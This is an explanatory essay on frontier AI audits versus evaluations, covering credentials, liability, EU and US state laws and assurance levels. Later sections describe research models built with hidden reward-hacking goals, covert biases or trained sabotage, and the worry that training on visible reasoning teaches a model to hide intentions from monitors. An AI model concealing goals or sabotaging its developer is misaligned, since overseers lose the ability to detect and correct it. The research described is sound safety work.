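In the United States, a certified public accountant signs a company's audit. Accountants must pass a national exam, gain supervised experience and get a licence from a state board, which can take it away. Nobody needs a licence to evaluate an AI model. In interviews for *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a study of how evaluators report their work, ten experts said that people judge evaluators mostly by reputation and by impressions of their earlier work.

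Researchers on algorithmic discrimination noticed the problem before most frontier evaluators had started. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini surveyed 152 people in or around algorithmic auditing and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They warned that without common standards, it was hard to verify claims that a product had been audited. They recommended formally evaluating auditors and possibly accrediting them.

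In December 2023 a group of researchers and auditing firms founded the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) reports that it planned a code of conduct, training and eventually a certification programme. One founder, Shea Brown of the auditing firm BABL AI, said that everybody was talking about standards and forgetting the people who would apply them. The association wanted auditors to answer only to the public or a regulator and to have no financial ties to the companies they examined, a demanding rule for firms whose clients may be those companies.

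ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that audit and certify AI management systems, including the competence of their staff. These auditors check whether a company has suitable procedures for managing AI. They don't need to know how to elicit a model's hacking skills, and their certificate wouldn't mean that the model lacks them.

Frontier evaluators have focused on working conditions, as in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. But a team could have all the time it needed and still be bad at elicitation.

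Since there is no credential, the developer often decides who is qualified. Anthropic says that reviewers of its risk reports must have significant experience with dangerous capability tests and know how such tests can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. They must also have no financial stake in the company and no close personal relationship with anyone there. These are sensible auditor criteria of the kind NTIA asked for, but Anthropic wrote them and chooses the reviewers.

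A licence for frontier evaluators would be hard to design. Testing a model's knowledge of pathogens takes different skills from testing its ability to attack a browser, and an exam on the methods of 2023 would have been little use with Astra. Evaluators also benefit from the developer's inside knowledge. When ARC tested one of Anthropic's models in 2023, it kept its approach largely to itself to stay impartial. According to Semafor, Anthropic later concluded that telling ARC more beforehand would have helped it find concerning behaviour.

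But accountants also learn practices that go out of date less quickly, such as keeping records, declaring conflicts of interest and refusing to sign a conclusion the evidence doesn't support. Evaluators could adopt common rules on these without agreeing on how to test models for bioweapons risk. Brundage and colleagues have proposed an accreditation scheme for frontier auditors.

### What evaluators leave out of their reports

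Readers could partly make up for the lack of credentials if evaluators described themselves and their work fully. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to early 2025, by developers, non-profits and government institutes. They found that most reports described what the evaluators had tested and how, but said much less about the evaluators themselves:

| Information | Reports that included it, out of 20 |
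|---|---|
| Limitations | 18 |
| Assumptions | 12 |
| The evaluators' expertise | 12 |
| Their access to the model, computing power or time | 7 |
| A way for the public to send feedback and corrections | 5 |
| Peer review or a quality check before publication | 4 |
| The evaluators' background | 3 |
| How the developer or organisation chose them, conflicts of interest or contract terms | 3 |
| When the results would go out of date | 0 |

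Only three reports gave any information on selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and all three came from developers. That information was mostly about people who had done the same tasks for comparison with the model, rather than about the evaluators. None of the seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes scored above zero on this point, although outside evaluators have the most to gain from showing that they are independent.

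Staufer and colleagues scored how fully each report described the work, not how good the work was. A report that said it had had no review, and explained why, would have got full marks for that item. A low score therefore means that readers had less information, not that the evaluation was bad. The sample is small and predates the embedded teams of 2026, whose terms are partly public.

Evaluators aren't solely to blame for the gaps. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, only eight asked for information on matters such as how evaluators were chosen and paid, and only two asked about evaluators' access and resources. None of the six company policies, which included those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, asked about access and resources.

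Staufer and colleagues propose that evaluators add an "audit card" to each report, a checklist covering who they are, what they tested and how, what access they had, who paid them and who reviewed the result. They use "audit" for any formal evaluation by an organisation, so even a developer's test of its own model would get a card. Filling one in takes time that evaluators often lack, readers would still have to trust the answers, and the card wouldn't supply the missing standard for what a model must do to pass.

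## What does the choice of word change in law?

The word "audit" has little legal effect by itself. Calling a report an audit or an evaluation doesn't settle whether its author is liable, or to whom. The legal effects come from statutes, contracts and court decisions, many of them developed for accountants. But legislators who want an independent examiner and a conclusion tend to write "audit", while those who will accept a developer's own tests tend to write "evaluation". The word used in a law is therefore a fairly good guide to the duties the law imposes, with at least one important exception in Europe.

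### What auditors owe to people who rely on them

An accounting firm that audits a listed American company has to be independent of the company and keep its working papers for seven years. Investors can sue the firm if the company sells shares to the public using accounts that the firm certified and that were materially wrong. These duties come from securities law, so a team that tests language models doesn't take them on by calling its work an audit.

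Where no such statute applies, courts have been wary of making auditors liable to strangers. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender relied on a balance sheet that accountants had certified, and the borrower turned out to be insolvent. New York's highest court refused to make the accountants pay for carelessness alone, because one mistake could expose them to claims from any number of people they didn't know. It still allowed a claim for fraud. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to an investor who used the audited accounts to decide whether to buy its shares.

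Many American courts now follow a middle rule, under which a professional who carelessly supplies false information may be liable to the limited group of people it was meant to guide in a business transaction. The rule applies beyond audits. If an evaluator wrongly tells a hospital group considering a chatbot that the chatbot refused every dangerous request, the evaluator may owe the hospitals a duty of care. An auditor whose report goes only to the developer's board may owe the hospitals no such duty. The rule concerns financial loss, so someone physically injured with the chatbot's help would need another legal basis for a claim.

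Contracts can widen or narrow these duties. The UK safety institute gave developers feedback without any warranty that it was accurate, and a private auditor can negotiate similar limits with a client.

### Two European laws

European Union law requires both audits and evaluations. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (2022) requires audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 55 of the AI Act (2024) requires providers to evaluate general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations.

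| | Digital Services Act, Article 37 | AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | "Independent audits", at least once a year | "Model evaluation", including adversarial testing, with no fixed interval |
| Who acts | An outside organisation that the platform pays | The provider of the model |
| Against what | The platform's duties under the act and its commitments under codes of conduct | Standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, with no pass mark |
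| Independence | No related consulting for a year before or after, no fee that depends on the result, and at most ten years in a row with one platform | No rule for whoever runs the tests |
| Result | A written opinion: positive, positive with comments, or negative | Documented tests, which the provider uses to identify and reduce risks |
| After a bad result | The platform has a month to set out what it will do, and must justify ignoring any recommendation | The provider must assess and mitigate the risk |

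Google falls under both laws, as the owner of a very large search engine and as the developer of Gemini. An outside firm must give a yearly opinion on whether Google Search meets its obligations, but Article 55 lets Google test its own models.

In practice the two laws are somewhat closer than this. A platform chooses its own auditor, much as a listed company does. Model providers can follow an EU code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code asks them to bring in qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions such as when a provider has searched and found nobody suitable.

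Article 92 of the AI Act also provides for a much more powerful kind of evaluation, which the EU's AI Office can carry out itself or assign to independent experts, for example when the provider's own information is insufficient. If the evaluation raises serious concerns about systemic risk, the European Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk, and it can also restrict or withdraw a model. An auditor under the Digital Services Act can only give a negative opinion and recommend changes. So an evaluation can have more legal force than an audit if a regulator carries it out and can act on the result.

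### Red-teaming in the 2023 executive order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Under this definition, testers cooperate with developers, and dedicated teams usually do the work using adversarial methods. The flaws could be harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations or risks of misuse. The definition covered discrimination, the main concern of the earlier algorithm auditors, but did not require testers to be independent or reach a conclusion.

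The order required companies developing the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the federal government. They had to disclose any serious flaws they found, but no particular result would have blocked a release under this part of the order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

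### Five state laws

States have since passed their own laws on frontier AI, and only Illinois requires audits of developers:

| Law | Must a frontier developer undergo an audit? | Who counts as an auditor? | Criteria | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No. It must publish a safety framework and disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved | No definition | The developer's own framework | January 2026 |
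| New York RAISE Act, as amended | No. It has similar duties to assess risks and disclose | No definition | The developer's own framework | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | The law's requirements, including that the developer follow its own framework | January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | No | Anyone who conducts a covered audit for a third party; the state can designate experts among them | Standards that a state agency will identify | Rules for designation due by January 2028 |
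| California AB 1405 | No, but anyone who conducts a covered audit must register | Anyone who assesses an AI system for a third party | Widely recognised industry standards, where suitable ones exist | January 2029 |

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change in Illinois as a move from developers' own documents to independent verification. *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says the audit has no equivalent in California or New York law. Otherwise Illinois largely copied the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

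### How the Illinois audit works

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) refers to both evaluators and auditors. When a large developer releases a model, it must disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", and can truthfully say that none were. But it must hire an auditor every year. This duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations.

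The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience working with specialists in frontier safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm like Accenture could audit Anthropic while also working with it to get businesses to adopt its AI tools.

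Auditors get access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer has published. The developer can make them read confidential material on its premises and restrict their note-taking. In their report, auditors must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's main section, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls. They must also describe their methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs the report. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy with a summary, and must keep the full version while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward.

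These rules supply much of what METR lacked when it tested GPT-4, but the auditor's criteria still come partly from the developer. If a company promises in its framework to run a bioweapons test before every release and then skips one, the auditor can report a deviation. But if the company sets the framework's danger threshold too high, it can comply with the act and still release a dangerous model. The auditor checks whether the company kept its promises and met its legal duties, and doesn't have to decide whether the model is safe.

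A bad report isn't a violation in itself. But a company that fails to follow its own framework can face a penalty, and a signed report would give the state's attorney general useful evidence. The maximum penalties are small for such large companies. For a company with $500 million in revenue, they compare with the Digital Services Act as follows:

- Illinois, first violation: $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue
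- Illinois, each later violation: $3 million, or 0.6%
- Digital Services Act, maximum fine: 6%, or $30 million

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the Illinois act. The act creates no private right of action, meaning an injured person can't sue under it, and it contains no penalty for a careless auditor. It leaves other legal remedies in place, so anyone who relied on a bad audit would have to sue under the general rules that courts developed for accountants and other professionals.

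The act lets Illinois accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own safety reporting rules, but only if that law also requires substantially equivalent independent audits. A federal system of voluntary evaluations wouldn't meet this condition.

### California regulates auditors first

California approved two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, but neither requires frontier developers to hire one. AB 1405 regulates people who do audits. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), which analyzes an earlier draft, describes the bill as setting minimum standards for AI auditing under any state statute.

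The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines an AI auditor as anyone who "assesses an AI system or model on behalf of a third party". METR or Apollo Research could meet that definition whatever they call themselves. But the duty to register applies only to a "covered AI audit", an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer follows the safety framework that SB 53 requires is probably a covered audit, but testing whether a model can hack a server probably isn't.

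The law never defines "audit" itself, so a firm could call its review of a company's controls an evaluation and claim that it doesn't need to register. A court would probably look at what the firm did, but this is one of the few places where the choice of word might affect a legal duty.

Registered auditors have to keep their evidence for at least ten years and report the limits of their work, including any gaps in access. They can't audit anything they helped design or operate. If Goodfire helped build OpenAI's monitoring of training runs, for example, it couldn't later conduct a covered audit of that monitoring. They also can't assign anyone who, as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. This could be inconvenient because many evaluators used to work for developers.

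An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for a year after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they take part in the audit, so they could start negotiating as soon as it ends. The state can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can satisfy many of the requirements by following their profession's existing standards.

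The other law, SB 813, lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813*, an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, calls them "effectively super-auditors" who could assess whether a system exceeds the legal minimum. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, emphasises that the framework is voluntary. The two laws also define an AI auditor differently. SB 813's definition explicitly includes universities and non-profits, but is limited to those who conduct a covered audit.

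SB 813 also addresses how much an audit counts in court. An early version would have given certified developers a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified model had injured somebody, the court would have presumed the developer was careful unless the victim showed otherwise. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that an audit met one of the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case, so a developer can still use the audit in its defence but doesn't get the presumption.

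### "Auditor or evaluator"

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence uses the words "evaluations" and "audits" together. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

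The companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The auditor or evaluator would assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The companies also promised that an internal team would check the same systems, and that an independent board committee would receive the reports and make sure any problems are fixed.

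This is closer to an audit than a benchmark, because the outsider examines the company's controls and reports to people who are supposed to act. But the company decides what its controls are intended to do. If it intends a monitor to review 1% of its agents' actions and the monitor does so reliably, the control is operating as intended, even if 1% is far too little.

The "or" matters because people expect different qualifications and conclusions from an auditor than from an evaluator, and the quoted text doesn't specify the qualifications or the conclusions. A company could hire an accounting firm to give an opinion on all its controls, or a small research group to test one monitor, and claim either way to have kept its promise. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, though the companies agreed to meet and develop standards.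 The accord gives the board committee a right to the reports but doesn't promise them to the public.

The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". In November, Desai (2026) wrote a column, *Schellman CEO*, about what its headline called the deal's "giant loophole", and asked who audits the AI auditors. Avani Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it could gain business if companies had to hire accredited auditors. California's register would partly answer Desai's question, but only from 2029 and only for audits connected with state law.

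The looser wording may have helped six competitors to agree, and it lets specialists such as METR take part without claiming to be accountants. These advantages matter while few people are skilled in both AI evaluation and auditing. But even if the companies had used only the word "auditor", they would still have needed to say what the auditor must conclude and who may read that conclusion.

### Researchers without a mandate

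An Illinois auditor can see a company's records because the company has to provide them. A graduate student who finds a way around a chatbot's safeguards has no right to see such records, and her attempt may have broken the company's terms of service. The company could close her account or threaten to sue. Independent researchers are therefore in much the same position as the people who scraped websites for discrimination audits a decade earlier.

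*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) asks developers to make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under a technical safe harbour, it would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. Researchers need both because a promise not to sue doesn't help much if they lose access to the model.

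A company can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal who types the same prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggested that the company could let independent bodies such as universities vet researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Outside vetting would give the company less chance to favour friendly researchers, though the company could still dispute whether somebody had followed the rules.

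A safe harbour would give researchers who follow the rules the same protection whether they call their work evaluation, red-teaming or auditing. It wouldn't give them access to internal records or unreleased models, or a right to make the company respond. It would also depend on each company's promise, and a company that withdrew its promise could discourage research even if it never sued anybody.

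### Did developers avoid "audit" to limit liability?

Evaluators and governments mostly gave reasons other than legal caution for their choice of word. A cautious company lawyer might still prefer a word that promises less than "audit", which invites readers to rely on the result. METR, for example, said it had not audited GPT-4 because it lacked the access and the formal role that an audit would need. OpenAI described the same work as red-teaming without explaining why it chose that term.

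The clearest documented concern about responsibility came from the British government, which said its institute would take no responsibility for release decisions. This is close to a worry about liability, but it concerned the examiner's responsibility, whereas the suspicion is that developers wanted to protect themselves.

Developers would also have gained less from avoiding the word "audit" than it might seem. A careless audit opinion creates legal risk mainly for the person who signs it. A favourable opinion can help the audited company show that it took care, and the early version of SB 813 would have made certification a considerable advantage in court. An unfavourable audit report could help someone sue the company by showing that it knew about a danger, but so could an unfavourable evaluation.

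A company might prefer legal protection that requires no audit. In February 2026, an Illinois senator introduced a separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). It would shield a frontier developer from liability for critical harms that it hadn't caused intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The bill shows that the idea of trading disclosure for protection had reached a legislature, but it isn't evidence of why anyone used the word "evaluation" in 2022.

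OpenAI and Anthropic later supported laws that use the word "audit". According to MLex (2026), both backed the Illinois law and both California laws, and argued in Illinois that more capable systems needed new standards. But the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 in its *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), and several technology trade associations opposed SB 813.

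The two developers' support is evidence that they didn't fear the word "audit" itself, at least by 2026. It doesn't show that they welcomed liability, because the Illinois law caps penalties at a few million dollars and gives injured people no new right to sue. They may also have changed their minds as their models became more dangerous and regulation more likely.

The claim that developers avoided "audit" to limit liability is a fairly weak inference from their incentives. It is somewhat stronger for evaluators, who by calling their work an audit would have put their names to an opinion they didn't think their methods could support. The agreements METR signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in its early years would be better evidence than anything the companies did in 2026, especially if the agreements restricted what METR could call its work or who could rely on it.

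## Would the name "audit" bring more accountability?

A developer is accountable if somebody can make it explain what it has done and can act on a bad answer. Calling an assessment an "audit" does not make a developer accountable by itself, but Brundage and colleagues hope that an agreed kind of audit could help. In January 2026 they proposed that frontier AI auditors examine a whole company, with access to non-public information, and state openly how much they had taken on trust. Some of them work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could carry out such audits, so they have a stake in the proposal as well as experience of the problem.

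### Why audit the whole company?

Most outside assessments focus on models. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate test of a model can still mislead people about the company. The best-known product may be well controlled while a riskier model runs inside the company. A model may pass its test and then become more dangerous when the company gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter. Components that are safe alone can be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may contribute to harm through a long chain of automated steps. Strong security around a product doesn't help much if thieves can copy the model from the company's servers.

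Auditors would therefore look at a company's AI systems, computing hardware and governance together. They might learn from hardware records about a large training run that nobody had mentioned, or from interviews that staff routinely cut corners. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They would not cover broader changes to society, such as people losing skills by leaving work to AI.

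### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Auditors at the higher levels get more access and check more for themselves. Their cost estimates are very uncertain, and their dates for the top two levels assume that significant investment begins soon.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Estimated cost | Feasible when? |
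|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months, with outside access to several versions of a system and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says, including that staff follow its written policies | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least, with some access to model internals, extensive documents and staff interviews | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
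| AAL-3 (high) | Several years, with full access to all models and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | That nobody has found a way to cheat that the system's designers never imagined | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

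Suppose a company has secretly trained a powerful model. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors would probably miss it. At AAL-3 they should notice a major training run, if they can account for the company's computing power. At AAL-4 they should detect even a fairly small one. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need AAL-4 to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's researchers inside Anthropic now have some of the access that AAL-2 calls for, but an audit's level also depends on how much the auditors check independently.

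Brundage and colleagues concede that AAL-1 wouldn't count as an audit under some other professions' standards. They still call it one because it provides meaningful evidence beyond a company's own assessment. But an AAL-1 auditor can report only that they found no glaring problems, and readers may well expect more from an "audit".

### METR's review as an early audit

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. In that report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote that Anthropic was publishing it as practice for possible future duties under its own policy. The report, published in October 2025, argued there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage, such as by undermining safety research or poisoning the training data of later models.

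METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes about ten weeks of work. Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, an internal review by another team, and sample data from its own tests. METR then listed the assumptions its conclusion would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm each one.

One assumption was that Anthropic hadn't penalised the model in training for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning. Such training could teach a model to hide those intentions from anyone monitoring it. Anthropic first answered that training had put only negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

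METR also wanted to question employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It couldn't directly verify the company's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. METR's main disagreement was that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims by something like instinct, without spelling them out in its reasoning. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under their non-disclosure agreement and changed nothing.

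The review mostly fits the description of AAL-1. METR examined a narrow question about two closely related models, saw a limited set of internal documents and relied heavily on the company's statements. But AAL-1 auditors would normally also run their own tests, whereas METR drew on measurements it had made earlier for other purposes. The field is also small. Three people from METR co-wrote the proposal that classed its review as an audit, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-wrote the Anthropic report, had advised METR's team when it was ARC Evals.

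METR, which once refused the title of auditor, has since done more reviews of this kind. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and in May METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument about the risks of AI automating research. In a pilot with several companies, METR also gained more freedom to publish, because none of them had the right to approve the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Even so, METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

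### Searching a model for hidden goals

Researchers at Anthropic also use "audit" for a more open-ended kind of investigation. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an alignment audit as a systematic investigation of a model's tendencies, including flattery and hidden goals. The auditors may have no specific claim to check and have to find out what, if anything, is wrong.

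To see whether such a search could work, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden goal and asked teams of researchers to find it. They trained the model on fake documents about invented biases in the system that scores a model's replies during training. The model learned to exploit those biases for a better score, and further training taught it to hide this. The teams didn't know what they were looking for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the goal.

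METR wasn't surprised by this result. It expected auditors to catch behaviour so common and easy to trigger, especially if they could read the training data. It was less sure that Anthropic would catch something rare or sophisticated.

People can't repeat this kind of test once they know the answer, so Bricken and colleagues had AI agents try it. A single agent found the goal 13% of the time under realistic conditions, partly because it tended to fixate on its first idea. When the researchers ran many agents and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Success depended heavily on tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data.

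Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much larger test. They made 56 models by using four combinations of training methods to implant each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

- Ordinary chat only: 35.5% of runs succeeded
- With the best tool, in which another model writes varied openings for the target to complete: 58.0%
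- Average across all tools on the hardest group of models: 22.2%

One tool, which altered a model's internal workings to make it more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3%. Models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

An alignment audit that finds no problems is therefore weak evidence that the model has none. These models may even be easier to investigate than real ones, because researchers implanted each behaviour deliberately and narrowly.

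Anthropic has also tested a lighter version of the audit it performs before releasing a model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave an Anthropic researcher five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company. The researcher used an automated auditor and identified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone exposed only one saboteur, because its summaries of about 2,100 conversations left out clear evidence against the other two. The result shows that human auditors are still useful, but the test was fairly easy, since nobody had trained the saboteurs to evade an audit.

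Anthropic's system cards for Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 include work by automated auditors, so the public can read some of the findings. But even a good audit is an evaluation by the developer when Anthropic's staff run it and Anthropic decides what to do about the findings.

### Auditors who report to the board

The internal audits that Raji and colleagues proposed in 2020 would each examine one product before its launch. In most large companies, internal audit is a permanent function that checks the company's own controls and reports to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) dates this function to the 1930s. A chief audit executive proposes a plan based on the company's main risks, and the board approves it.

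Internal auditors could examine matters that outsiders rarely see, such as how staff use unreleased models and who can override a decision to delay a release. Gomez and colleagues think model tests give the most direct evidence of dangerous capabilities but are expensive and quickly go out of date. Governance audits are cheaper, and their findings stay current longer because a company changes its decision-making rules less often than its models.

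The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks developers to make someone responsible for assuring the board that risk management is adequate, but lets them decide who does the work. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists when needed.

An internal auditor may find it hard to stay independent in a fast-moving company that its founders still run. Brundage and colleagues think internal audits alone are too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance. An auditor might tell the directors that staff had skipped a safety review, and the directors might fix the problem without the public hearing about it. That would still be better than the directors not knowing.

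The table compares these uses of "audit" with the four features of an audit in the strong sense:

| | Independent party | Criteria set in advance | Conclusion for outsiders | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI audit, as proposed | Yes, with stricter rules at higher levels | Company policies, law and industry practice, but few detailed standards | Yes, with a stated level of assurance | An oversight body could discipline the auditor; pressure on the developer would come from laws, customers or insurers |
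| METR's 2025 review | An outside non-profit that needed Anthropic's cooperation | Anthropic's own claims | Yes | None required, though Anthropic revised its report |
| Alignment audit by the developer | No | Usually none | Only if the developer publishes one | The developer decides |
| Internal audit | Independent of the teams it examines, but not of the company | Company policies and legal duties | Usually not, because it reports to the board | The board can order changes |

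### What audits have failed to prevent

*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) highlights a finding by Birhane and colleagues that AI audits outside universities often led to significant sanctions and changes. In one case, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office fined TikTok for misusing children's data. University researchers with the same evidence could only have published it, because they have no power to impose fines.

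Birhane and colleagues also thought auditors should focus less on measuring a system's performance and more on why they were assessing it and what they wanted to change. They warned that audits could reinforce existing inequalities of power, and that powerful organisations could use them to appear accountable without being so.

Financial audits have legal backing and still sometimes fail badly. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, lost its customers after Enron collapsed. But in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, independent policy analyst Keller Scholl writes that governments have since avoided destroying other large accounting firms because they worry about having too few of them. Scholl gives the example of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, whose accountants faced a fine of just $745,000.

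He thinks the credit-rating agencies are an even better warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans together and paid these agencies to rate how safe the bundles were. If an agency wouldn't give the top rating, the bank could go to a competitor. Government certification didn't stop the agencies from giving top ratings to bundles that were much riskier than they looked. An agency that insisted on accuracy would have lost business immediately, while any penalty for leniency was years away.

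Scholl was criticising a proposal by the non-profit Fathom, one of whose staff co-wrote the frontier auditing paper with Brundage. Under the plan, governments would license private organisations to verify AI systems against public safety standards. Developers who chose to take part would get some protection from liability. Scholl expects verifiers to compete by doing the minimum quickly and cheaply. Customers might not object, because much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on other people. Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping around, but Scholl thinks it would also remove the competition that was supposed to improve the tests.

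His comparison fits a market of paid auditors better than it fits METR, which takes no fees from AI companies. But laws that require audits will probably create such a market, since donors are unlikely to pay for all the audits.

Even an honest audit can mislead people who expect too much from it. METR agreed with Anthropic's report that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 was low. The report didn't cover the risk of the model helping a novice produce biological weapons, so METR's agreement didn't extend to that risk, but a hurried reader could still conclude that METR had found the model safe.

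### What the advocates would change

Brundage and colleagues agree that audits can fail in these ways, and cite Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as examples. They want auditors to avoid depending too much on any one client, and to keep audits separate from consulting. They also say the lead auditor should sign the findings, a practice that has improved results in finance. By the end of 2026, they want progress towards payment systems that don't make auditors dependent on the companies they examine. At AAL-3, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit.

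An oversight body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board could revoke bad auditors' accreditation. It might have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first. An auditor who expected this would have a reason to be careful now, instead of worrying only about a disaster many years away.

Auditors would state their level of assurance and everything they had left out, so that readers wouldn't expect too much. A conclusion would lapse if the company changed the model or its safeguards enough to undermine it. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it.

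Brundage and colleagues hold a view close to Scholl's on liability. They warn that giving companies broad legal protection in return for shallow audits would make things worse for almost everyone. But they also think auditors may need some protection, because a small firm might refuse to examine the most dangerous systems if one lawsuit could ruin it. Since protection would also give auditors less reason to be careful, they want it to cover only those who follow good practice, and they want someone to remain liable for any harm.

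These proposals address much of Scholl's criticism. If a public body assigned and paid auditors, they could still compete to do good work for that body, provided it could recognise good work. But frontier AI has no such body yet, and the state laws that address some of these conflicts of interest haven't fully taken effect. A company that adopts the word "audit" before these safeguards exist may gain public trust it hasn't earned.

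### When "evaluation" is the better word

Suppose researchers want to know whether a new model can do something dangerous that no earlier model could, and nobody has written a standard to check it against. If they call their testing an audit, people may think the model has met such a standard. "Evaluation" is more accurate because it means only that someone has examined the model.

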